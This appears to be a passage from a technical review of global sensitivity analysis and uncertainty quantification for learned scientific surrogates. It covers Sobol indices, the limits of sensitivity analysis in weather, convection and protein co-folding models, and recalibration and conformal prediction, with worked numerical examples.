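Even a correct derivative describes sensitivity at only one point. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) notes that the derivative is hard to interpret over a wider region if the function is nonlinear and uncertain. Global methods instead vary the inputs over their whole ranges.

Morris screening needs the fewest model runs of the common methods. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input at a time by a fixed step, and records each input's effect, which is the change in the output divided by the step. Repeating this from, say, ten starting points takes 10(*d* + 1) runs for *d* inputs. An input is influential if its average effect, ignoring signs, is large. Effects that differ between starting points indicate a curved response or an interaction with another input. In the example function,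 the effect of *x*₂ is always 2, while the effect of *x*₃ is 3*x*₁, which can be positive or negative and would average to zero if the analyst kept the signs.

In *A comparative analysis of metamodels for lumped cardiovascular models*, Hanna, Varsos and colleagues (2024) used Morris screening on a simulation of blood circulation with more than 40 inputs. They built their surrogates on ten inputs that were both influential and clinically relevant. Morris screening ranks inputs by influence but does not estimate how much of the output's variation each one accounts for.

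### Dividing up the variance

Sobol's method divides the variance of a model's output among the inputs and their interactions. The analyst treats the inputs as independent random variables with chosen distributions, which makes the output random too. The function splits uniquely into a constant, a term for each input alone, a term for each pair, and so on, provided that each term averages to zero over any of its inputs. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

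The example function is already in this form if each input is uniform between −1 and 1. Such an input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3.

| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| 2*x*₂ | 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 | 0.5 |
| 3*x*₁*x*₃ | 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1 | 0.375 |
| **Whole function** | **8/3** | **1** |

The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share it contributes alone:

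*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*f* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*f*)

We compute the numerator by holding *x*ᵢ fixed, averaging the output over all the other inputs, and measuring how much that average varies as *x*ᵢ changes. The first-order indices here are 0.125, 0.5 and 0. The index of *x*₃ is zero because, for any fixed *x*₃, the term 3*x*₁*x*₃ averages to zero over *x*₁.

The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

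*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*f* | all inputs except *x*ᵢ)] / Var(*f*)

This is the average variance that remains when only *x*ᵢ is free to vary. The total indices are 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5 for *x*₁, 0.5 for *x*₂ and 0.375 for *x*₃. They add up to 1.375 because the interaction counts towards both *x*₁ and *x*₃. An analyst who wants to drop an unimportant input should look at its total index, because *x*₃ would seem useless from its first-order index alone.

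### Estimating the indices by sampling

Most models do not split into terms so conveniently, so analysts estimate the indices from repeated runs. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) gives a standard estimator for the first-order index:

1. Draw *N* random sets of inputs and run the model on each to get outputs *s*.
2. In each set, keep *x*ᵢ but redraw every other input, then run the model again to get outputs *s*′.
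3. Compute [mean(*ss*′) − mean(*s*) × mean(*s*′)] / [mean(*s*²) − mean(*s*)²].

The two runs in a pair share only *x*ᵢ, so any covariance between their outputs must come from *x*ᵢ. That covariance equals Var(E[*f* | *x*ᵢ]).

To estimate the total index *T*ᵢ, the analyst redraws only *x*ᵢ, keeps the other inputs fixed, and divides half the average squared difference between the two outputs by the output variance. At (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) the example function equals 0.7, and changing *x*₃ to −0.6 makes it −0.8, so half the squared difference is 1.125. Over many such pairs the average tends to 1, and dividing by the variance, 8/3, gives *T*₃ = 0.375.

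Hanna and colleagues say the analysis takes up to (2*d* + 2)*N* runs for *d* inputs and *N* starting sets, so ten inputs and 2,048 starting sets would take up to 45,056 runs. They used about 45,000 runs on their fast circulation model. At an hour per run, the same analysis would take about five years on one machine, so analysts run a surrogate instead. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points for a network that predicts diabetes from only eight clinical measurements. They consider the method practically impossible for large image networks, where every pixel is an input.

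They also tested whether the indices had identified useful inputs. A network retrained on only the four most influential inputs was right for about 80% of test patients, compared with 82.5% for the original network and 69% for one trained on the other four inputs.

Some surrogates need no sampling to compute sensitivity indices. A polynomial chaos expansion is a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated under the input distribution, so the squares of its coefficients give the indices directly. *Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) presents a neural network with the same property. The network leaves out interactions among three or more inputs, so it cannot detect them.

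### An input that never varied

Suppose *x*₃ was 0 in every training example. The term 3*x*₁*x*₃ is then always 0 in the data, and a model that learns *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ fits them perfectly. The model's total indices are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, while the true ones are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375, so the analysis misses *x*₃, understates *x*₁ and overstates *x*₂. Evaluating the model at more sample points would make the estimates of its indices more precise but would not correct these errors.

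The main limitation of sensitivity analysis on a learned model is that an index of zero can mean either that the input has no effect in nature or that the training data never showed its effect. A network trained without weight decay may also make the opposite error, because its unused random weights can make it respond strongly to an input without any basis in the training data.

### The choice of ranges

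The indices also depend on how far the analyst lets each input vary. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) stresses that an input's contribution to the variance depends on both its distribution and the function. The table gives the total indices of the true example function for three such choices.

| Ranges | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
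| *x*₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, others unchanged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| *x*₃ from 0 to 2, others unchanged | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Halving the range of *x*₂ raises the indices of the other two inputs, although nothing about them has changed. A claim that one input matters more than another is therefore incomplete without the input ranges. If those ranges extend past the training data, part of each index depends on how the surrogate extrapolates.

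### Correlated inputs

The variance shares sum to the total variance only if the inputs are independent. Let *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where both inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each input then has a first-order index of 0.95, because knowing one almost determines the other. Each total index is only 0.05, because little variance remains once the other input is fixed. Since the total index is smaller than the first-order index, it can't be interpreted as the input's own share plus its interactions.

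Treating correlated inputs as independent causes a different problem. Skinfold thickness and body mass index tend to rise together, but independent sampling pairs a thick skinfold with a low body mass index as often as with a high one. The network then extrapolates to combinations that few real patients have, and these predictions count as much towards the sensitivity indices as any others.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) computes Sobol indices with correlated inputs for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, not neural networks. Another option is Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. With independent inputs, the example function's shares would be 0.3125, 0.5 and 0.1875. Shapley shares add to 1 even when inputs are correlated, but unlike Sobol indices,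 they don't separate an input's own effect from its interactions.

### How surrogate error affects the indices

A sensitivity index computed from a surrogate has two sources of error. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) distinguishes the sampling error, which shrinks with more runs of the surrogate, from the bias caused by using the surrogate in place of the original model.

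Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proved a limit on the bias that a surrogate introduces into these indices. Let *ε* be the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true output. Every first-order and total index computed from the surrogate is then within *ε* of its true value, and if the true value is 0, the estimate is at most *ε*². With an error of 10%, these limits are 0.1 and 0.01.

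Since *R*² equals 1 − *ε*², modellers can calculate the limit from this familiar score. An *R*² of 0.99 corresponds to *ε* = 0.1, but at an *R*² of 0.9, which many would call good, an index can be wrong by up to 0.32. The actual error is often much smaller. Hanna and colleagues' neural surrogates scored above 0.98, where the limit is about 0.14, yet their total indices were nearly identical to the original model's. That test was favourable because the training data came from the same ranges and sampling scheme as the analysis.

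Panin's limit holds only if the modeller measures *ε* over the inputs used in the analysis. For the model trained with *x*₃ held constant, *ε* is 0 on held-out data with *x*₃ = 0, but 0.61 over the full input ranges. Panin also gives a version for models trained on a different input distribution, which multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how well the training distribution covers the one used in the analysis. If an input never varied in training, that factor is infinite, so the limit provides no guarantee.

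The type of surrogate can bias the indices in a predictable direction. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, used a spline method that tends to leave out less important inputs, so it overstates the influence of the important inputs and understates that of the rest. They regard this as a benefit because it separates the two groups more clearly, but it is a drawback for anyone looking for a weak effect that becomes strong outside the training data.

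### A distribution over each index

A BNN can be used to put an error bar on each Sobol index. The analyst draws a set of weights from the posterior, computes every index for that network, and repeats this for many draws. The spread of each index across the draws measures its uncertainty. Collins and colleagues describe the same procedure for other Bayesian surrogates. They tested seven of these on an artificial problem with 12 inputs and 500 training points, which covered the whole input range of the analysis. All seven identified the important inputs correctly, although their prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow.

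Computing a sensitivity index for each posterior draw can give a different result from averaging the predictions first and computing one index. Suppose a Bayesian model has the form *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *cx*₁*x*₃, where only *c* is unknown, and *x*₃ was always 0 in training. The data contain no information about *c*, so its posterior equals its prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. For a given *c*, the total index of *x*₃ is *c*²/(15 + *c*²). Across posterior draws, its median is 0.21, and 5% of draws give more than 0.70. If the analyst averages the predictions first, *c* is replaced by its mean of 0, so the index is 0. Hart and colleagues make the same point with a random model in which one input only scales the noise. Averaging over the noise first makes that input appear irrelevant, however much it varies.

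*Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) separates the surrogate's uncertainty from the sampling error. It draws many functions from a Gaussian process and uses resampled points to estimate each sensitivity index repeatedly for each function. Variation in the estimates across functions comes from the surrogate, and variation across resamples comes from the sampling. If the surrogate contributes more, running the surrogate more often won't help much, and the analyst needs more runs of the original simulation.

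These distributions are only as reliable as the posterior. If no member of a deep ensemble uses *x*₃, the index for *x*₃ is 0 in every member and its distribution has no spread.

### Which inputs cause the epistemic uncertainty?

An analyst can also apply sensitivity analysis to the error bar instead of the prediction. Pash and colleagues found the undersampled part of their flame data by plotting epistemic uncertainty against one quantity. Sensitivity analysis can extend that search to all the inputs by apportioning the uncertainty among them.

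In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues differentiate the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations with respect to each input, then average the sizes of these derivatives over the test data. They first tried this on artificial data in which one input set the shape of the curve and a second set the noise. The method correctly linked epistemic uncertainty to the first input and aleatoric uncertainty to the second.

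Their data on a ship's gas turbine contain a real example of the *x*₃ problem. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor were constant throughout the dataset. The network's prediction hardly responded to either input, but its epistemic uncertainty responded strongly to both. Ordinary sensitivity analysis would have suggested ignoring these inputs, while the epistemic version correctly showed that they were untested.

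Derivatives can still miss an input that was constant in training. If the epistemic uncertainty has a smooth minimum at that constant value, its slope there is zero. A safer approach is to vary the inputs over their intended ranges and use Sobol's method to divide the resulting changes in epistemic variance among them. In the model with unknown *c*, that variance is 9*x*₁²*x*₃², so *x*₁ and *x*₃ have the same total index, 0.64, and *x*₂ has an index of zero. The training data cover *x*₁ well, however, and its index is nonzero only because the unknown term multiplies it by *x*₃.

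*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) addresses such cases by attributing an ensemble's variance to both single inputs and pairs of inputs. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) avoids them with a network that adds up a separate function of each input. The network's predictive variance is a sum with one part per input, but the network cannot represent an interaction between inputs, such as 3*x*₁*x*₃.

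Comparing each input's range in the training data with its intended range takes almost no computation, and would reveal that *x*₃ was constant in training even if every member of an ensemble ignores it. To find out whether *x*₃ affects the output, the modeller has to run the original simulation. In the example function, changing *x*₃ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 4 when starting at (1, 0, 0), but leaves it at 0 when starting at (0, 0, 0). The modeller should therefore change *x*₃ from several starting points.

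## Which weak points has sensitivity analysis revealed?

Sensitivity fidelity is how closely a model's responses to changed inputs match a trusted reference or established physics. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a second criterion alongside forecast error. The paper's experiments show that a model can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

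### Four accurate models of convection

Chen and colleagues tested four networks on Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below and cooled from above forms rising and sinking plumes. The networks were a Fourier neural operator; a variant of it called AFNO; a Swin Transformer, which relates points to each other within small windows; and IFactFormer-RB, which relates them along one axis at a time. They trained all four on the same 50 simulations with the same loss function and tested them on 20 others.

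The reference sensitivities came from an adjoint, a program that works backwards through a conventional simulation to find how one output depends on every input. Automatic differentiation does the same for a network. The output was the average temperature of a small target region 20 steps ahead. Because the flow carries heat, this temperature should depend mostly on the fluid upstream. The adjoint showed a continuous band of sensitivity along the edge of a plume that later entered the region.

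If **g** is the list of reference sensitivities and **ĝ** is the network's list, the relative error is |**ĝ** − **g**| / |**g**|. Cosine similarity compares only the lists' patterns, and is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
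| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Fourier neural operator | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

Every model's average forecast error stayed below about 12% for 100 steps, but three of the four had an average relative error above 1 in their sensitivities. That is worse than a model with no sensitivity to anything, which would have an error of 1. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, yet its sensitivities were no better than those of the worst forecaster. They formed scattered patches of opposite sign where the adjoint had one continuous band. Rescaling would not help much, because a pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.3 has a relative error of at least 0.95 at any scale.

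Ordinary test error would not have revealed this. There was a hint of it in a more physical score, the error in the total heat carried by the fluid, where the Swin Transformer's error grew until it exceeded AFNO's. The experiment covers one two-dimensional flow, and the researchers regard their explanations of why the designs differ as hypotheses.

Wrong sensitivities also distort error bars. For small errors in the starting state, the variance of a forecast is **g**ᵀP**g**, where **g** is the vector of sensitivities and P is the covariance matrix of the errors. If two inputs have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true sensitivities are 2 and 1, the forecast's standard deviation should be 0.1 × √5, or 0.22. A network with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1 would give 0.11, even if its forecast from the exact starting state were perfect. When Chen and colleagues started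 the simulation and the networks from the same perturbed states, IFactFormer-RB responded most accurately and the Swin Transformer least.

They then examined CTEFNet, a network that uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It has no matching adjoint, so they checked its sensitivities in three other ways. The average pattern over 11 El Niño events did not depend on any single strong event. The gradients correctly predicted how CTEFNet's own output would change when the researchers altered its inputs. The pattern also agreed with known mechanisms, such as the feedback in which a warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, which warms it further.

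CTEFNet's sensitivity maps agreed with known mechanisms, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with an adjoint. The mechanisms predict the location and sign of the sensitivity, but not its size. The researchers also matched mechanisms to the maps after computing the maps, which makes agreement easier to find. Writing down the expected signs beforehand would make the test stricter.

### Cyclone Xynthia

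Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used the gradients of an AI weather model, SFNO, to compute how the cyclone's winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared these gradients with published results from the adjoint of a physics-based model.

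In the physics-based model, the winds depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide. SFNO's sensitivity maps for moisture, temperature and wind had nearly the same shapes but were smoother. Changing the starting state in the direction of the gradient strengthened the storm's winds, and the opposite change weakened them. When the researchers moved the change 20° west, the forecast hardly responded, as it should.

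The analysis also found two weak points. SFNO's winds depended on humidity high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. SFNO also relied heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of other variables. This may explain why the surface pressure changed less than in the physics-based model. The same reliance appeared for two typhoons.

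Forecast error did not reveal either problem. SFNO's typical error in wind energy over the bay was 58 m²/s², compared with 82 for the leading European physics-based model. However, the comparison of gradients is only qualitative, because the two models differ in resolution, variables and starting data. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, so the test was not an extrapolation, although memorisation is unlikely because the storm made up only 0.01% of the examples.

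Other weather models have done worse. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with a conventional model. NeuralGCM combines physical equations with learned closures. According to the summary in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026), GraphCast lacked the expected upstream sensitivity and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold, and NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to the next. Higgs and colleagues also describe a success from *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), in which the gradients of GraphDOP, a model that learns directly from weather observations, ranked the different types of observation sensibly.

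Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested GraphCast's gradients differently, using them to adjust the starting states of 732 past forecasts until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average ten-day error by 86%. If the adjustments only corrected errors in the starting states, they should also help other models, but they cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at best. Pangu-Weather's own errors may account for some of the difference, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly compensate for errors in GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar improvements in both models, and this contrast is a good reason not to generalise from Xynthia alone.

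### A system with known sensitivities

The true sensitivities of the atmosphere are unknown, so Higgs and colleagues used a system for which they could calculate them. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection with three equations:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Its solutions circle two lobes and switch between them irregularly. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and the network's *R*² on held-out data was 0.9999.

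The network's sensitivities tended to be least accurate where its forecasts were most accurate. Forecasting was easier inside a lobe, where nearby solutions stay together. Small errors do not grow there, which is probably why a network can forecast well even with the wrong sensitivities. Between the lobes, where a tiny change can decide which lobe comes next, forecast errors were larger but the network's sensitivities were closer to the true ones. Part of the pattern may come from the score, which compares the directions of the two sets of sensitivities. Where the true sensitivities are small, a slight absolute error in the network's sensitivities can change their direction considerably.

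Higgs and colleagues also used the known equations to grade seven methods of explaining a network's prediction, which fell into three groups that measure different things. Unlike a gradient, an attribution divides the prediction among the inputs. One simple attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient. For *f* = 3*x* at *x* = 0, the gradient is 3, but this method gives 0. Near the centre of the Lorenz system, *x* and *y* are close to zero, so the method gives them low scores where the forecast is most sensitive to them.

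For most methods, the sizes of the scores correlated strongly (0.86 to 0.99) with those of a reference for the question the method addresses, but only weakly (0.19 to 0.33) with those of a reference for a different question. One method did worse than the rest of its group because it discards negative contributions. Gradients are therefore a better choice for a scientist who wants to know how a model responds to a changed input, even if an attribution map looks more intuitive.

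### Gradients that are consistent but implausible

Without a physical reference, researchers can still check a model's gradients against its own outputs. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* for cBottle, a generative model that turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere, given inputs such as sea surface temperature, date and time of day. They changed these inputs, multiplied each change by the corresponding gradient, and compared the total with the actual change in the output.

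cBottle's gradients passed the consistency check. For the yearly average of the planet's net radiation, the typical mismatch was 0.07 watts per square metre, compared with 0.23 in an earlier project that used physics-based models. But the sensitivity of this radiation to Pacific sea temperatures was 10 to 100 times larger in cBottle than in that project. The check could not have detected this, because it doesn't compare cBottle with anything else.

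Dobra and colleagues suggest that cBottle may also depend strongly on the date, which its sensitivity to sea temperature alone does not capture. Suppose temperature *T* and a seasonal variable *s* are always equal in the training data. Then *T* and 10*T* − 9*s* fit the data equally well, but the second formula is ten times as sensitive to *T*. Both would have the same test error on real dates, and they would differ only if somebody changed the temperature without changing the date, as in a study of a warmer climate. Dobra and colleagues also warn that cBottle may not produce physically realistic atmospheres when the sea is 2 K warmer.

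### Convection schemes that crashed climate simulations

A wrong response can do more damage when a model's output feeds back into its input. Early neural-network closures for convection often made climate simulations crash, even when they were accurate in tests on a single column of air. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020), Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues used the networks' Jacobians to find out why.

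One network was trained on a detailed simulation to predict storms. Conditions in the lower atmosphere trigger storms, which carry moisture upward, so humidity higher up rises and falls with rainfall but is largely a result of the storms. The network nevertheless used this upper-air humidity to predict them, and a climate simulation that included the network crashed after six days.

Brenowitz and colleagues combined the network's Jacobian with simple equations for gravity waves to calculate which small waves would grow. They found that growing waves were dangerous if they travelled faster than about 5 metres per second. They then repeated the calculation without some of the upper-air inputs.

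| Upper-air inputs kept | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Full climate simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not reported |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not reported |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Ran stably |

Removing upper-air inputs did not help a second network, trained on a different climate model. When its crash began, some waves were growing at about 1 per day, fast enough to make them 1,100 times larger in a week. The researchers smoothed the network's response by averaging 128 predictions from slightly different inputs. With random changes of up to 15% in the inputs, no simulation lasted more than 21 days, but with 20% some ran longer. They do not recommend this as a general solution, because large random changes push the inputs outside the training data.

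A simpler sensitivity check would have missed the problem, because both sets of networks correctly predicted stronger heating and drying in moist, unstable air. However, the second network overestimated heating and moistening in the moistest and least stable conditions, so breaking down its test error by condition would have given some warning.

Later work showed that stable schemes are possible. In *Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics* (2021), a network replaced all the small-scale physics in a US weather model and ran stably for a year. But *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) still describes stability as very sensitive to the training data, the choice of input heights and the loss function. Some of its tests used the learned scheme only in the tropics and a conventional one elsewhere. Behrens and colleagues still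 reported crashes in 2024.

### Altering a protein's binding site

Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule (a ligand) that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81% of cases. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold3 and three similar models respond correctly when the binding site changes.

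Three tests each replaced every amino acid (a building block of the protein) that touches the ligand. One used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction between the protein and the ligand. Another used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings. The third replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

Physics-based simulations of the protein CDK2 and its ligand, ATP, provided a reference for judging the models' predictions. In the simulations, ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% after the glycine change and 0% after each of the other two changes. All four co-folding models still put ATP in its usual position after the glycine change, which is not clearly wrong given the 42%. The other two tests are stronger evidence against the models. After the phenylalanine change, which filled the pocket, two models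 left ATP entirely inside the pocket and the other two kept it nearby. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues repeated the changes with AlphaFold3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs. When the original prediction was correct, the ligand stayed in the same position more than half the time, whichever change they made. AlphaFold3's confidence score did not distinguish these cases from the rest. Among predictions scoring above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% had the ligand in its original position after the change, compared with 78% without any change. A co-folding model always returns a structure, so a low score is the main way its output could indicate that the ligand no longer binds.

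Three of the four models behaved the same way on MEK1, a complex absent from their training data, so memorisation of individual complexes can't fully explain these failures. A more likely explanation is that most of the models look up related proteins and use them as additional inputs. Changing a few amino acids probably doesn't change which proteins are found, so much of the input stays the same.

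The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, AlphaFold3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar with one extra group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1's response was probably too strong. They report such simulations for only two proteins and no laboratory measurements of the altered proteins. Some of the 285 ligands may therefore stay in place in reality, especially after the glycine change.

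### What a correct response does not guarantee

A sensitivity test is only as reliable as the physical expectation behind it. The Lorenz equations give an exact answer, but the adjoint of a weather model contains that model's own errors, so a mismatch between it and a learned model doesn't show which is wrong. Scientists also use learned models on questions for which they have no expectation. An odd response may then be an error or a discovery, and they need a measurement or a run of a trusted simulation to tell which.

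A correct gradient at one point doesn't guarantee a correct response further away. The ReLU network that continued the curve *x*² as a straight line had the correct slope of 6 at *x* = 3, the edge of its training data, but its slope was still 6 at *x* = 6, where it should have been 12.

Weather models may have the same limitation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it failed to predict them. SFNO, which responded well in the Xynthia test, is an updated version of FourCastNet. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different versions of the model and different kinds of storm. But a model's correct response to a storm like those in its training data is weak evidence that it would respond correctly to a stronger one.

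A modeller should therefore repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to those in which the model will be used. For a closure intended for a climate 4 K warmer, the modeller would change a few inputs in a detailed simulation of that climate and check whether the closure responds the same way. The changes should be as large as those expected in use, because a small change can miss a threshold such as the onset of a storm.

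## Can the warnings be made more reliable?

Some remedies change how a network is trained, by adding artificial "unknown" points or diverse output heads. Most others work on a finished model by correcting its error bars, checking its inputs separately, or helping the modeller choose the next calculation. Outside the training data, each remedy needs either true values from the new region or an assumption about it.

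### Rescaling the error bars

The simplest form of recalibration multiplies every error bar by the same factor. To find this factor, the modeller divides each held-out error by its stated standard deviation and takes the root-mean-square of the results. If three held-out errors are 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations, the factor is √(14/3), or about 2.2. Multiplying by this factor makes the error bars the right size on average for cases like the held-out ones.

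Rescaling the error bars, or applying any other increasing function to them, leaves their order unchanged. It therefore can't correct cases like carbon under extreme compression, where the error bars sometimes shrank as the errors grew.

How much recalibration helps also depends on where the held-out data comes from. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026), recalibration on data from the same collection as the test set reduced miscalibration for every model, by more than 90% in the best case. Recalibration on a combined calibration set still helped in most cases, but usually less.

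A correction that varies with the input can change the ranking of predictions by uncertainty. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes one that depends on each atom's surroundings. When the data differed strongly from the training data, this correction gave a higher correlation between uncertainty and error than simpler corrections did. Its performance levelled off after 25 to 50 labelled arrangements of atoms.

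A flexible correction can also remove a useful signal. In *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026), an ensemble's uncertainty for a perfect nickel–aluminium crystal grew about tenfold as the simulated sample got larger. A trained correction removed most of this trend, but it also lowered the uncertainty for crystals with a missing atom, which made them harder to distinguish from familiar crystals.

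### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases, and it comes with a proof about coverage. To get intervals with coverage 1 − α, the modeller does the following:

1. Train the model and set aside *m* calibration cases that it has not seen.
2. Compute a score for each calibration case, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take number *k*, where *k* is (*m* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
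4. Add that score to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose nine calibration errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5, and the modeller wants 80% coverage. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.9, so a new prediction of 5.0 gets the interval from 4.1 to 5.9. The new case's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. For 95% coverage *k* would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval would be infinite. A finite interval at that level requires at least 19 calibration cases.

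The proof holds for any model, however inaccurate, but it requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition fails if the calibration cases are at room pressure and the new case is at a million atmospheres.

Data from a single experiment can break the condition too. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, predicts the stress in soft tissue as a machine stretches it. Successive measurements on one sample are strongly correlated, so Bahmani treats each stretching curve as one case and uses the largest score on it. This gave wider intervals than pooling all the points.

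Bahmani's networks predict a lower and an upper limit for the stress, and the conformal step moves both limits outwards by a fixed amount. In a test on simulated artery wall, the new samples were stretched further than any in the training or calibration data. The model followed the true response well beyond that range, but at very large strains the intervals became narrower than the variation between samples. The correction was learned at smaller strains and stays the same size, so the intervals can widen further only if the network's extrapolated limits move apart. Bahmani notes that the intervals mainly represent aleatoric uncertainty and leave out errors in the model.

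### Weighting for a known shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Each calibration score gets a weight:

*w*(*x*) = (probability density of *x* in use) / (probability density of *x* in the calibration data)

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration cases are at low pressure, with errors of 1, and ten are at high pressure, with errors of 5. The ordinary 80% interval is plus or minus 1. If half of the new cases are at high pressure, this interval covers only 50% of all new cases. Weighting multiplies each error's count by its group's share of the new cases divided by its share of the calibration cases. This weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, at low pressure and 0.5/0.1, or 5, at high pressure. Each group then has a total weight of 50, so the 80% point falls among the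 high-pressure errors and the interval widens to plus or minus 5.

Weighting can only give more weight to errors already in the calibration data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the condition that any set of inputs with zero probability in the calibration data must also have zero probability in use. Weighting therefore cannot help at high pressure if the calibration data contain no high-pressure cases.

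Near the edge of the data, the intervals can become infinitely wide. The method also gives the new case a weight, and it assigns that weight to an infinite score because the new case's error is unknown. If the calibration weights add up to 100 and the new case has a weight of 30, then 23% of the total weight is at infinity. An 80% interval can leave out only 20% of the weight, so it must be infinitely wide. The warning is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a number.

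In practice the modeller has to estimate the density ratio, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out, and an estimate that is too low hides the problem. The same paper cites a limit on how much a shift of unknown form can reduce coverage. The limit depends on how much the two distributions differ, and it guarantees almost nothing if they don't overlap.

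### Intervals that widen with distance

Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, make the correction depend on an input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. They measure the size of prediction errors at various distances and fit a lower and an upper curve around them. They then widen each prediction by the average of the two curves inside the training region and by the upper curve outside it.

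On eight standard regression datasets, these ranges contained practically every true value, both near the training data and far from it, but they were often extremely wide. Outside the training data, the average range for concrete strength was 13 times as wide as the span of the middle 90% of outcomes. For a ship propulsion dataset, it was 242 times as wide, and almost as wide near the training data. Ranges this wide are less informative to an engineer than the lowest and highest values in the dataset.

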